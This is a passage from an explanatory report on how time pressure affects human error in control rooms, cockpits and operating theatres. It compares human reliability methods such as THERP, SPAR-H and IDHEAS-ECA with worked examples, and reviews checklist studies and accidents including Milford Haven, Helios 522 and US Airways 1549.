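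| 0.2 | 0.06 | 23.1% | 0.08 seconds |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 23.1% | 0.32 seconds |

In the first three rows, halving *a* from 0.24 to 0.12 saves about a third of a second and adds 7.5 percentage points of error. Halving it again saves only half as much time and adds twice as many points. A cautious person can therefore speed up with fairly little added error, but someone who is already hurrying will add much more.

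The last two rows have the same error rate for different reasons. In the third row, the person decides on too little evidence. In the fourth, the evidence is poor, perhaps because the display is hard to read, and the person is slower as well as less accurate. Telling this person to take more care would reduce errors but slow decisions further, while a clearer display would improve both speed and accuracy.

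The model behind this formula fits single decisions between two fixed options, usually made in about a second or less, with evidence arriving at a steady average rate. It would be a mistake to use the formula to estimate a control room's error rate, because a crew diagnosing a plant may have a dozen possible causes to consider and may not have thought of the right one. They choose which instruments to look at, talk to each other, and change the plant by acting on it. The evidence also changes as the accident develops.

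The formula also assumes that the evidence favours the right answer on average, so more of it always helps. Instruments can break this assumption. Ten displays that depend on one failed sensor offer little more evidence than a single display, and all ten favour the wrong answer. In the model this would make *v* negative, and a more cautious person would be wrong more often. The model is therefore only an analogy for a crew. It suggests that demanding less evidence saves time and usually reduces accuracy, but experiments with trained people are needed to measure how much accuracy falls.

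### Time pressure in simulators

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2007), by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 93 regional airline pilots worked through six scenarios set in automated cockpits. In each, the pilots called up whatever information they wanted, then gave a diagnosis and a decision. The researchers reported that time pressure had a strong negative effect on both the search for information and the accuracy of the diagnosis. The effects were worse when some of the information conflicted with the rest, which is when pilots most need to search for longer.

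The pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and those who looked at less information were, on average, more confident. A supervisor who asks a hurried pilot or operator "are you sure?" may therefore learn little from the answer. The researchers were also surprised to find that it made no difference whether the first information came from an automated system or another source.

Conflicting information also impaired diagnosis in a simulated process control experiment that combined high and low time pressure with different kinds of information. Participants with conflicting readings took longer to reach correct hypotheses and were more likely to end with a wrong diagnosis than those whose readings agreed. Time pressure changed how often participants switched between displays and how long they took to finish.

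Well-rehearsed actions seem to suffer less under pressure than diagnosis does. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vicki LeBlanc and others tested paramedics in a simulated cardiac emergency. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out the practised actions on the checklist, but they communicated less well, remembered less about the case and were rated lower overall. An auditor who checked only whether the steps were done would have missed this decline. The researchers varied stress rather than the time available, so the result bears only indirectly on time pressure.

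The NRC also has a large database, SACADA, of records from licensed nuclear crews training in simulators. It breaks each exercise down into small tasks. Before the exercise, instructors record the conditions of a task, including whether the time is expansive, nominal or barely adequate. Afterwards the database also holds a rating of how each crew did. According to Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago (2018), in *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities*, 12 to 15 crews typically performed each scenario. In manipulations, the tasks in which someone operates a control, crews were unsatisfactory in 47 of 3,463 cases, or 1.4%.

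Azarm, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, looked for conditions associated with more failures in the same records. For manipulations, they identified five: barely adequate time, several demands at once, an irreversible action, a control on a back panel, and a "non-standard" situation. They counted 8 failures in 451 manipulations with barely adequate time, and 20 in 778 with several demands at once. The two groups share 320 cases, and subtracting these separates shortage of time from competing demands.

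| Conditions | Manipulations | Unsatisfactory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time without competing demands | 131 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Competing demands without barely adequate time | 458 | 13 | 2.8% |
| Both | 320 | 7 | 2.2% |
| None of the five conditions | 1,970 | 14 | 0.7% |

When barely adequate time was the only one of the five conditions present, the failure rate was almost the same as when none were. When there were competing demands, the rate was about four times as high, even if time was not especially short. The rate was higher still for work at a back panel, with 4 failures in 84 manipulations, which may be consistent with the pressing of the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse.

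In the row for both conditions, five of the seven failures came from 16 performances in which the situation was also non-standard and the action irreversible. These numbers match one scenario that Nelson and colleagues single out. Without it, all the manipulations with barely adequate time have 3 failures in 435, or 0.7%, the same as the baseline. One reading is that trained crews can carry out familiar actions in barely adequate time, and that failures become more likely when the action is also unfamiliar and irreversible.

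The evidence for that reading is weak. With only three failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%, so a doubling of the baseline is quite possible. The conditions were not randomly assigned, and "barely adequate" is an instructor's judgement rather than a measured ratio. The figures also cover only the operation of controls, usually after someone has worked out what to do. The pilots in Mosier's study had to work out what was wrong, and time pressure clearly worsened their performance. Together, the results suggest that time pressure impairs diagnosis before it impairs practised action, though no single experiment here tested both.

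### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

A crew with hours to act can still fail when it faces competing demands. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several processes at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators spent about five hours trying to regain control of the plant. Early that afternoon, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

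According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a valve that should have let liquid out of a processing column was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid kept entering the column until it overflowed into the pipework leading to the refinery's flare, which burns off waste gas, and part of that pipework failed. The company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

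In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out what it means and respond to it in that time, so the ratio of time required to time available was far above one for the alarms. But the operators had most of the morning for their most important task, which was to discover that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it.

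They might have found the problem by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out, but the control panel's graphics did not give them the overview they needed. The Health and Safety Executive also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. More time with the same displays would probably have brought more alarms and no better diagnosis. An overloaded crew therefore needs fewer demands or a better picture of the plant, while a crew that is only short of time needs an earlier signal or a quicker response.

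Overload can still cause a shortage of time. Each alarm the operators stopped to handle delayed the diagnosis, while liquid kept collecting in the flare system. By the last eleven minutes, they were probably both overloaded and short of time. Shutting the unit down earlier would have eased both problems, because it would have stopped the flow into the column without anyone having to find the closed valve first.

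## Predicting the probability of error

Serious accidents are too rare for analysts to measure how often crews fail by counting failures, so they estimate a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions. An HEP of 0.01 means that about one in a hundred attempts would fail if crews could repeat the task many times under those conditions. Because the HEP depends on both the task and the conditions, the same operator may have a very low HEP for opening a valve during routine operation and a much higher one for opening it after a trip. The methods for estimating HEPs, known as human reliability analysis, treat a shortage of time quite differently, and the choice of method can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

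### From one error to a plant's risk

A probabilistic risk assessment starts from events that could lead to damage, such as a loss of feedwater, and traces the combinations of further failures that would let the reactor core overheat. Some of these are human failure events. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's own risk analysts, defines a human failure event as the failure or unavailability of a component, system or function because of human inaction or inappropriate action. Analysts assign each of these events a probability, as they do for the failure of a pump.

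Suppose a plant loses its main feedwater once in ten years, its backup pumps then fail one time in a thousand, and the crew fails to start feed and bleed cooling with a human error probability (HEP) of 0.02. The frequency of core damage by this route is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.02, or two in a million per year. If the true HEP is 0.2, the frequency is ten times higher. At least for accidents in which the crew is the last defence, an error in the HEP changes the calculated risk by the same factor.

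NRC analysts use a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model of each plant, which already contains HEPs. These are industry averages that Idaho National Laboratory reviewed, so they don't describe a particular crew or shift. After an event or an inspection finding, an analyst may need to re-estimate an HEP for the actual conditions, or add a human failure event that the model lacks.

### Stress multipliers and the doubling rule

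THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is one of the oldest methods and the source of many numbers used in later ones. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft from Sandia Laboratories, describes the method. An analyst divides a task into small steps, looks up a human error probability (HEP) for each in a table, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results. Time pressure enters the calculation mainly as stress.

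| Stress level | Following a procedure step by step | Dynamic tasks, where the operator must keep responding to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (bored, not alert) | HEP × 2 | Not applicable |
| Optimum | HEP × 1 | HEP × 1 |
| Moderately high | HEP × 2 | HEP × 5 |
| Extremely high | HEP = 0.25 | HEP = 0.25 |

For experienced operators, a general human error probability of 0.003 for skipping or wrongly doing a step rises to 0.006 under moderately high stress if they are following a procedure, and to 0.015 if the task is dynamic. Swain and Guttmann assigned this stress level to situations where most people would feel a good deal of time pressure but not much emotional stress. Frequent practice could bring a task back towards the optimum stress level, but they strongly disagreed with plant staff who thought an operator was still highly skilled at a task last performed in a simulator many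 months earlier.

They based the multipliers of 2 and 5 on their own judgement, having found no objective data for them. Some data support the 0.25, though none come from nuclear plants. In a 1953 study of US Air Force crews who had survived emergencies in flight, 153 aircraft commanders described 2,450 critical actions, of which 360 (15%) failed to help or made matters worse. This isn't a proper error rate, because the study counted only reported actions, not all opportunities for error, and could not include reports from crews who died. In the other study, soldiers who believed that stray artillery shells were landing nearby had to repair a radio to call for help. They performed a third worse than a control group, largely because 8 of the 24 panicked and fled.

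Swain and Guttmann chose an error probability of 0.25 for reactor operators, between the aircrews' 0.15 and the raw recruits' 0.33, because they reasoned that the operators had practised emergencies less than the aircrews but were better prepared than the recruits. They gave it wide bounds, from 0.03 to 0.75, and called the lack of better data regrettable. The final 1983 edition kept 0.25 for dynamic tasks and diagnosis, but replaced it with a multiplier of five for experienced people following a procedure. An error probability of 0.003 then becomes 0.015 instead of 0.25, so an analyst's estimate can depend heavily on which edition they use.

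The 1980 draft also contains the doubling rule, which Swain first proposed in 1963. It applies when someone has very little time to correct a problem and knows that an attempt has failed. Each failure doubles the probability that the next attempt will fail. An operator whose first attempt has a 0.2 probability of failure has a 0.4 probability on the second and 0.8 on the third. After a third failure, the operator is certain to fail again, a state Swain and Guttmann describe as complete disorganisation.

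The rule makes retrying much less useful. If the first attempt has a 0.25 probability of failure, the second fails with probability 0.5 and the third is certain to fail, so the chance of never succeeding is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If each of three attempts failed independently with probability 0.25, the chance of all three failing would be less than 2%.

Swain and Guttmann supported the doubling rule with clinical experience of people under severe stress and with studies of naval pilots landing on aircraft carriers. The results of the pilot studies closely matched the rule, but this evidence is thin support for applying an exact factor of two to a control room, where a colleague can also take over. Swain and Guttmann nevertheless extended the rule from very high stress to moderately high stress. They also considered a halving rule, by which a person under optimum stress takes extra care after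 a mistake, but left it out of their analyses because it might overstate human reliability.

### Failure as a function of elapsed time

A time-reliability curve gives the probability that the crew has still not acted correctly after a given time, without taking the stress level into account. An early example is in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the NRC published in 1975. For a large loss-of-coolant accident, the curve put the HEP at 0.9 after five minutes, 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after a few hours. It started so high because the study assumed that operators would at first disbelieve their instruments, having thought such an accident would never happen.

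Swain and Guttmann reproduced this curve and called it speculative, since no such accident had occurred. They added that if the automatic safety systems did not work normally, the HEP would stay at 0.25 for as long as the stress lasted. They also warned that some people were misapplying the curve to small leaks, which usually leave a crew time to diagnose the problem.

The final edition of THERP has a separate curve for diagnosing an abnormal event. Its central estimate of the probability of error is 0.1 if the crew has 10 minutes, 0.01 with 20 minutes and 0.001 with 30. These estimates, which also came from judgement, fall tenfold with each extra 10 minutes.

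A curve of this kind combines crews that need a little longer with crews that have settled on a wrong diagnosis. More time will help the first group but may not help the second until something changes their minds. The NRC's 2025 handbook recommends a minimum human error probability (HEP) of one in 100,000 for any single human failure event, citing Three Mile Island, where the operators had hours. An analyst can justify a value as low as one in a million only if the response is well practised and familiar, there is expansive time, many indications call for the action, procedures and training help the crew notice its own mistakes, and the workload is low.

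### Time as a multiplier in SPAR-H

SPAR-H is a simpler method that the NRC developed for use with its plant models. It divides a human failure event into diagnosis, which includes deciding what to do, and action. Diagnosis starts at a nominal HEP of 0.01 and action at 0.001. The analyst then considers eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor that clearly affects performance gets a multiplier. For time, the main values are:

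| Time for diagnosis | Multiplier | Time for action | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | HEP = 1 | Inadequate | HEP = 1 |
| Barely adequate: about two thirds of nominal | 10 | About equal to the time required | 10 |
| Nominal | 1 | Nominal | 1 |
| Extra: up to twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 |
| Expansive: over twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 |

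The HEP for each part is the nominal value times all its multipliers, and the analyst adds the two parts together. Several bad conditions can push the product above one, which is impossible for a probability. The NRC's handbook gives a correction for this case, in which *N* is the nominal HEP and *M* is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = *NM* / (*N*(*M* − 1) + 1)

With barely adequate time (10), extreme stress (5) and a highly complex diagnosis (5), *M* is 250. The uncorrected HEP would be 2.5, and the corrected HEP is about 0.72.

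The handbook also warns against adjusting two factors for one cause. If operators are stressed only because time is short, multiplying by 10 for time and again for stress counts the shortage twice. The rule is reasonable, but the analyst must decide whether the stress has any other source, and two analysts could easily disagree.

### Working one action through IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, separates running out of time from failing when there is enough of it. Its basic formula is:

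HEP = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, if the crew works at a normal pace without complications. P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of an error that makes the action fail even though there is enough time. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both, so the formula multiplies the two chances of success and subtracts the result from one. Time pressure also raises P<sub>c</sub>, because hurrying makes errors more likely even for a crew that finishes in time.

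To find P<sub>c</sub>, an analyst identifies the critical tasks and asks how each could fail: in detecting a signal, understanding it, deciding, acting, or coordinating between teams. Each type of failure has a base probability that depends on how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Seventeen other factors, including time pressure and stress, can then increase it. IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of these factors, whereas SPAR-H multiplies its factors. If time pressure has a weight of 3 and a poor display has a weight of 2, IDHEAS-ECA multiplies the base probability by 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4, rather than by 3 × 2 = 6.

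Suppose a crew has 20 minutes from the first alarm to restore cooling water to a pump. The main way to fail is to misunderstand the readings, which has a base probability of 0.0025. The two weights above raise this to 0.01, which is P<sub>c</sub>.

Crews take 14 minutes on average, and their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The 20-minute deadline is (20 − 14)/4, or 1.5, standard deviations above the average. About 6.7% of crews are expected to miss it, so P<sub>t</sub> is 0.067. The HEP is 1 − (0.99 × 0.933), or about 0.076, and comes mostly from crews that respond correctly but too slowly.

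It is easy to see what would help most by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>t</sub> | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| Half as many errors | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| Alarm sounds four minutes earlier | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Time required is lognormal, with a median of 14 minutes | 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.110 |
| Time available varies, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes | 0.01 | 0.115 | 0.124 |

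Halving the errors hardly changes the HEP, while an alarm four minutes earlier cuts it by almost four fifths. With 30 minutes available, P<sub>t</sub> would be close to zero, so only reducing errors would help.

The last two rows show that 0.076 is probably too low. The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, because a few crews usually take much longer than the rest. In its standard spread, one crew in 20 takes more than about 1.6 times the median. That spread comes from an analysis of times that the Electric Power Research Institute had collected for work inside control rooms. The NRC warns that it may be too optimistic for jobs elsewhere in the plant, where times may vary more. At Davis-Besse, for example, operators had to reach locked rooms and open stiff valves.

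Treating the time available as fixed also makes P<sub>t</sub> too low, because that time varies with the state of the plant and with how quickly the crew dealt with earlier tasks. In one NRC example, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If exactly 30 minutes were available, P<sub>t</sub> would be 0.00013. If both times are lognormal, it is 0.0029. If the time available instead follows a Weibull distribution fitted to the same two percentiles, it is 0.025, nearly nine times as high as in the lognormal case. The lognormal and Weibull distributions differ mainly in their tails, which analysts usually know least about.

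The method doesn't include a way to estimate how much people will speed up when they see the deadline approaching. Speeding up would lower P<sub>t</sub> and raise P<sub>c</sub>, but the analyst enters the two separately. A crew that makes an error and corrects it will also take longer, so the two kinds of failure are not independent.

Time also affects recovery. An analyst may reduce P<sub>c</sub> for errors that the crew would catch, but only if the failed task can still be repeated, some sign reveals the error, someone is responsible for watching for it, and enough time remains. The base probabilities already come largely from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it. If a hurried crew skips those checks, the base values may be too low even before the analyst adjusts them.

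### The same action in SPAR-H

To apply SPAR-H, the analyst must divide the 14 minutes between diagnosis and action. Suppose diagnosis takes 10 and action 4. Idaho National Laboratory advises treating the time for action as nominal and giving the remaining time to diagnosis, which here is 16 minutes. That is more than the 10 required but less than the 30 that would qualify as extra time, so the multiplier is 1. If the other factors are also nominal, the HEP is 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.011.

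This is about a seventh of the IDHEAS-ECA result. An analyst who had the slowest crews in mind might call the time for diagnosis barely adequate, which would make the multiplier 10 and raise the HEP to 0.101, above the IDHEAS-ECA result. SPAR-H has no value in between, although roughly one crew in 15 would miss the deadline.

The NRC has not told its analysts which of these answers to prefer. Its December 2025 handbook says they may use either SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA and should consult an expert in human reliability before adding a human failure event. In 2006, the agency's commissioners asked for a single method or guidance on when to use each method. IDHEAS-ECA grew partly out of that request, and it also covers situations that older methods were not built for, such as setting up portable equipment after an earthquake. SPAR-H is quicker to apply, and an analyst who knows little about how long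 crews take may gain nothing from a method that depends on those times.

### Comparing predictions with real crews

Researchers have tested several methods by asking analysts to predict what crews would do in a simulator. In the International HRA Empirical Study, up to 14 licensed crews responded to ruptured steam generator tubes and losses of feedwater at the Halden simulator in Norway. About a dozen teams of analysts made their predictions without seeing the results.

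One comparison from the tube ruptures closely resembles Three Mile Island. A relief valve did not close fully after the crew had used it, and the crew had five minutes to shut the backup valve. All seven crews whose indicator wrongly showed the relief valve as closed missed the deadline, while all seven whose indicator correctly showed it as open met it. Both groups had the same amount of time, so a multiplier for time alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

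The analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Most teams used different methods, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the analyst caused the differences. To separate the two, a later US study had at least two teams use each of four methods to predict how four crews from an American plant would handle three scenarios. Teams using the same method still produced substantially different results, partly because they had different expectations of what the crews would face. The NRC has concluded from such studies that analysts need to describe the task thoroughly before they can calculate a realistic estimate.

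Neither study could check the HEPs very closely. If the true HEP is 0.01, 14 crews have an 87% chance of all succeeding. Even if all 14 succeed, the true HEP could plausibly be as high as 0.19, and if only four crews are tested and all succeed, the limit is above 0.5. The studies can show whether analysts identified the hard tasks and why they were hard, but not whether an HEP of 0.01 should have been 0.001.

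Larger collections of simulator records can give better estimates. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX framework records both errors and opportunities for error, so an error rate can be calculated. The SACADA records allow a rough check of how SPAR-H treats time. Barely adequate time by itself hardly raised the failure rate, with one failure in 131 operations of a control. SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 would have predicted about nine failures.

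SPAR-H's multiplier for barely adequate time looks too high for practised manipulations, though not necessarily for diagnosis. This is not quite a fair test of SPAR-H, since an instructor's "barely adequate" may be more generous than SPAR-H's, and unsatisfactory performance in an exercise is not the same as failing the whole action. Nor are the SACADA records an independent test of IDHEAS-ECA, because the NRC drew on SACADA to build it.

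### Expert judgement and old data

Critics object that many HEPs are opinions expressed as numbers. THERP's value for extreme stress came from bomber crews and frightened soldiers of the 1950s and early 1960s, and its lowest error rates came from weapons factories. Newer methods have the same problem. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a forerunner of IDHEAS-ECA for events that occur while a reactor is at power. The method was designed to reduce variation between analysts, but a panel of experts had to estimate its error probabilities.

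Experts can use a structured method to estimate the probability of error. Research for the NRC in the 1980s evaluated two such methods. In direct estimation, each expert writes down a probability. In paired comparisons, experts say which of two tasks is more likely to go wrong, and the analyst builds a scale from many such choices. People may find the comparisons easier, but the analyst still needs measured error rates for at least two tasks to convert the scale into probabilities.

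IDHEAS-ECA relies more on data. It combines the SACADA records with human error data of the kind that NRC staff gathered for a report through an extensive literature review. This is an improvement, but much of the literature does not study reactor crews or their tasks, so someone still has to judge how far a result from a cockpit or a laboratory applies to them.

Defenders reply that a risk assessment mostly needs to rank risks, which takes less precision than predicting them. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their numbers were adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. If every human error probability is three times too high, the order stays the same and the plant's owner will still address the largest risk first.

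The reply works when the errors are similar across the options being compared, but not when a decision depends on a threshold. The NRC grades the safety significance of inspection findings by colour, and the boundaries between colours are a factor of ten apart in added risk. In the cooling-water example, an analyst's choice between "nominal" and "barely adequate" time could therefore move a finding from one colour to the next.

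The choice of method can also change which improvement ranks higher. Suppose the owner of that plant can afford either an earlier alarm or better training. In IDHEAS-ECA, the alarm is much better, because it would reduce the HEP from 0.076 to 0.016, while training that halved the errors would reduce it only to 0.071. In SPAR-H, four more minutes would still count as nominal time, so the alarm would not lower the HEP. Highly trained operators get a multiplier of 0.5, so training would halve the HEP to about 0.006.

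Simulator data could help settle that disagreement without waiting for rare failures. Every run shows how long a crew took, whether or not the crew succeeded, so analysts could learn a good deal from a few dozen runs about whether 20 minutes is enough. If crews' times are as spread out as in the example, the earlier alarm is the better choice.

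## Checklists: what they prevent and when they fail

A checklist helps a crew forget fewer steps in the time they have. With a *read-do* checklist, someone reads out a step and someone carries it out before the crew moves on to the next, so they don't have to rely on memory. With a *do-verify* checklist, the crew carries out the steps from memory and then goes down the list to confirm the important ones. This check is a form of recovery because it gives the crew a chance to notice an error before it does harm.

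Airlines use both do-verify and read-do checklists. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study, reports that most routine checklists at the airlines observed were do-verify. A pilot first sets the switches in a fixed pattern across the panels, called a flow. One pilot then reads out each item on the list, and the other checks it and gives a standard answer. For "landing gear", the answer is "down, three green", which refers to the three green lights that show the wheels have locked. Emergency checklists are mostly read-do, because crews seldom perform those steps and can't rely on remembering them.

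A routine checklist is narrower than a procedure because it names only items the crew already knows how to handle. But many emergency "checklists" in aviation contain waits and branches, and are really short procedures in read-do form.

Some emergencies leave no time to find and read a checklist. For these, pilots memorize a few actions, called memory items. The list has to be short, because stress makes people forget. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) notes that some airlines and manufacturers have reduced the number of memory items for this reason.

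### The errors a checklist can prevent

Checklists work best against lapses. A read-do list prompts each step in turn, including the final steps that people tend to forget after achieving their main goal. A do-verify list gives them a second chance to notice an omission. It may also reveal a slip, such as a switch in the wrong position, though it may be too late to prevent the effect.

Checklists do little to protect against a wrong diagnosis. The crew has to decide what is happening before they can choose an emergency checklist, and they may carry out the wrong one without error. A checklist can help a little by starting with the conditions under which it applies, but someone who has already settled on a cause may believe those conditions are met when they aren't.

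A Helios Airways Boeing 737 crashed in August 2005 after its pilots missed a wrong setting three times. Before the flight, maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressurisation system in manual. The pilots should have set it back to automatic during their preflight work but did not. Do-verify checklists are meant to catch this sort of omission, but the pilots missed it again in two checklists, one before starting the engines and one after take-off.

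As the aircraft climbed, a warning went off because the cabin was losing pressure. The pilots apparently mistook it for a warning about the take-off settings and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on autopilot for about three hours before its engines stopped, and all 121 people on board died. An emergency checklist would probably not have saved them, because the pilots had misread the warning and would have looked up the wrong checklist.

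### Surgical checklists in hospitals and simulators

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

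A much larger comparison in Ontario found almost no change. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

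The two results may differ partly because the hospitals were different. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it, although the mix of operations was not the same. Hospitals that already do most of the checklist's steps have less to gain from being reminded of them.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a study and had local leaders, training and data collectors. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and reported very high rates. But a hospital can report that a team completed the list even if someone ticked the boxes while the surgeon was scrubbing. Even in the eight hospitals, teams carried out all six measured safety steps in only 57% of operations, up from 34%.

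Neither study had a control group that went without the checklist over the same period, so other changes could have affected the later figures. This is a bigger problem for Haynes and colleagues' estimate, because a hospital that joins a safety study may improve many things at once. Their result is good evidence that introducing a checklist with strong local support can reduce deaths, but weaker evidence that the checklist alone did so.

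Most of these operations were routine, so the two studies provide little evidence about time pressure. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues studied crises in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013). Seventeen operating-room teams went through 106 simulated emergencies, such as massive bleeding or cardiac arrest. Each team had a set of crisis checklists for half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. Because the same teams worked under both conditions, differences in skill between teams can't easily explain the gap.

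This is the strongest evidence here that a checklist helps in an emergency, but the conditions were favourable. The lists were in the room, the teams knew about them, and the researchers had chosen crises that the lists covered. The trial also measured steps missed by teams treating a mannequin, and some steps matter more to a real patient than others.

The paramedic experiment that Hou and colleagues cite does not add support for using checklists under stress, because the paramedics were not using one. In *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events* (LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues, 2012), researchers scored videos of 22 paramedics against a "checklist" of specific actions, and these practised actions held up under stress.

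Those scores did not differ significantly between the low-stress and high-stress scenarios (*P* = 0.12). Stress may still have affected the actions, but with so few people, any change was too small or too variable to detect. The decline in recall was also more specific than Hou and colleagues suggest. After the high-stress scenario, the paramedics wrote down more things that had not happened, but they did not leave out more of what had. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about practised actions under stress, but none about whether a written list helps.

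### How pilots use checklists on ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman studied why checklists fail to catch errors. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the written procedures. He recorded 899, of which 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, and 314 involved flying and operating the aircraft. The checklist deviations fell into six types.

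| Checklist deviation | Number | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a do-verify list as read-do | 48 | The pilot skips the flow, so nobody does the items that are only in the flow |
| Answering without looking, or wrongly | 43 | A captain answers "on" for an air supply that is off |
| Omitting an item or doing it incompletely | 42 | The pilot puts off an item and forgets to return to it |
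| Starting the list at a bad time | 31 | A first officer reads the taxi checklist while approaching a runway intersection |
| Reciting the list from memory | 17 | The pilot never looks at the card |
| Failing to call for the list | 13 | The other pilot has to suggest it |

In the first type, pilots skip the flow and go over the controls only once, with the checklist. At one airline, the checklist repeated nearly every item in the flow, and pilots may have seen little point in doing both. Some may also have been trying to save time. A shorter checklist, with only the most important items, would give them less reason to skip the flow.

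Pilots may answer a checklist item without looking because they remember setting the switch a minute ago, but that memory may come from one of hundreds of earlier flights, perhaps the one that morning. A pilot can also look straight at a wrong setting and see the usual one. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who hears "Pressurization?", looks at the landing altitude selector and answers "Set", although the panel also has six switches and another selector. When one answer covers several controls, a pilot can give it in good faith after checking only one, so Dismukes and Berman recommend a separate answer for each.

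Interruptions accounted for some of the omitted items, as expected from experiments in which a few seconds' distraction makes people lose their place. But in many cases Berman saw no interruption. Reading a familiar list becomes automatic, and slowing down to consider each item takes effort. One first officer made himself do this by pointing at each switch on the overhead panel as he named it.

Crews caught and corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations, or 14%. They caught 10 of the 13 cases in which nobody had called for a list, but only one of the 48 in which a pilot ran a do-verify list as read-do. Rank seems to have mattered. Monitoring captains caught 28% of the flying first officer's errors and other deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12% of the captain's. Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed less or spoke up less. Either way, a second pilot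 is a weaker check on the captain than having a two-pilot crew suggests.

Automation also weakened some checks. Shortly before an aircraft levels out, one pilot must call "1,000 feet to go", and a chime sounds at about the same moment. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots failed to make the call when required about a third of the time, often making it only after they heard the chime. If the pilots entered the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound, so a pilot who waits for it provides no independent check.

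The 194 checklist deviations were not necessarily dangerous. One airline's ten checklists had a total of 197 challenges and responses, each of which could go wrong in several ways, so an average of 3.2 checklist deviations a flight is a low rate. On the 31 flights whose outcomes the researchers analysed, 89% of all deviations had no visible effect. Berman was the only observer, and he judged whether pilots had looked at a control by the direction of their heads.

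Accident records suggest that rare omissions can contribute to accidents when checks fail to catch them. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

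### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. About two minutes later, roughly 2,800 feet above the ground, it hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

| Seconds after the bird strike | Event |
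|---|---|
| 8 | Captain turns on the engine ignition from memory |
| 10 | Captain starts the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity |
| 17 | Captain asks for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 39 | First officer reads out the first item |
| 109 | First officer reaches the step for switching the engines off before another restart |
| 153 | First officer reports no restart, and captain asks for the flaps |
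| 212 | Cockpit recording ends as the aircraft reaches the river |

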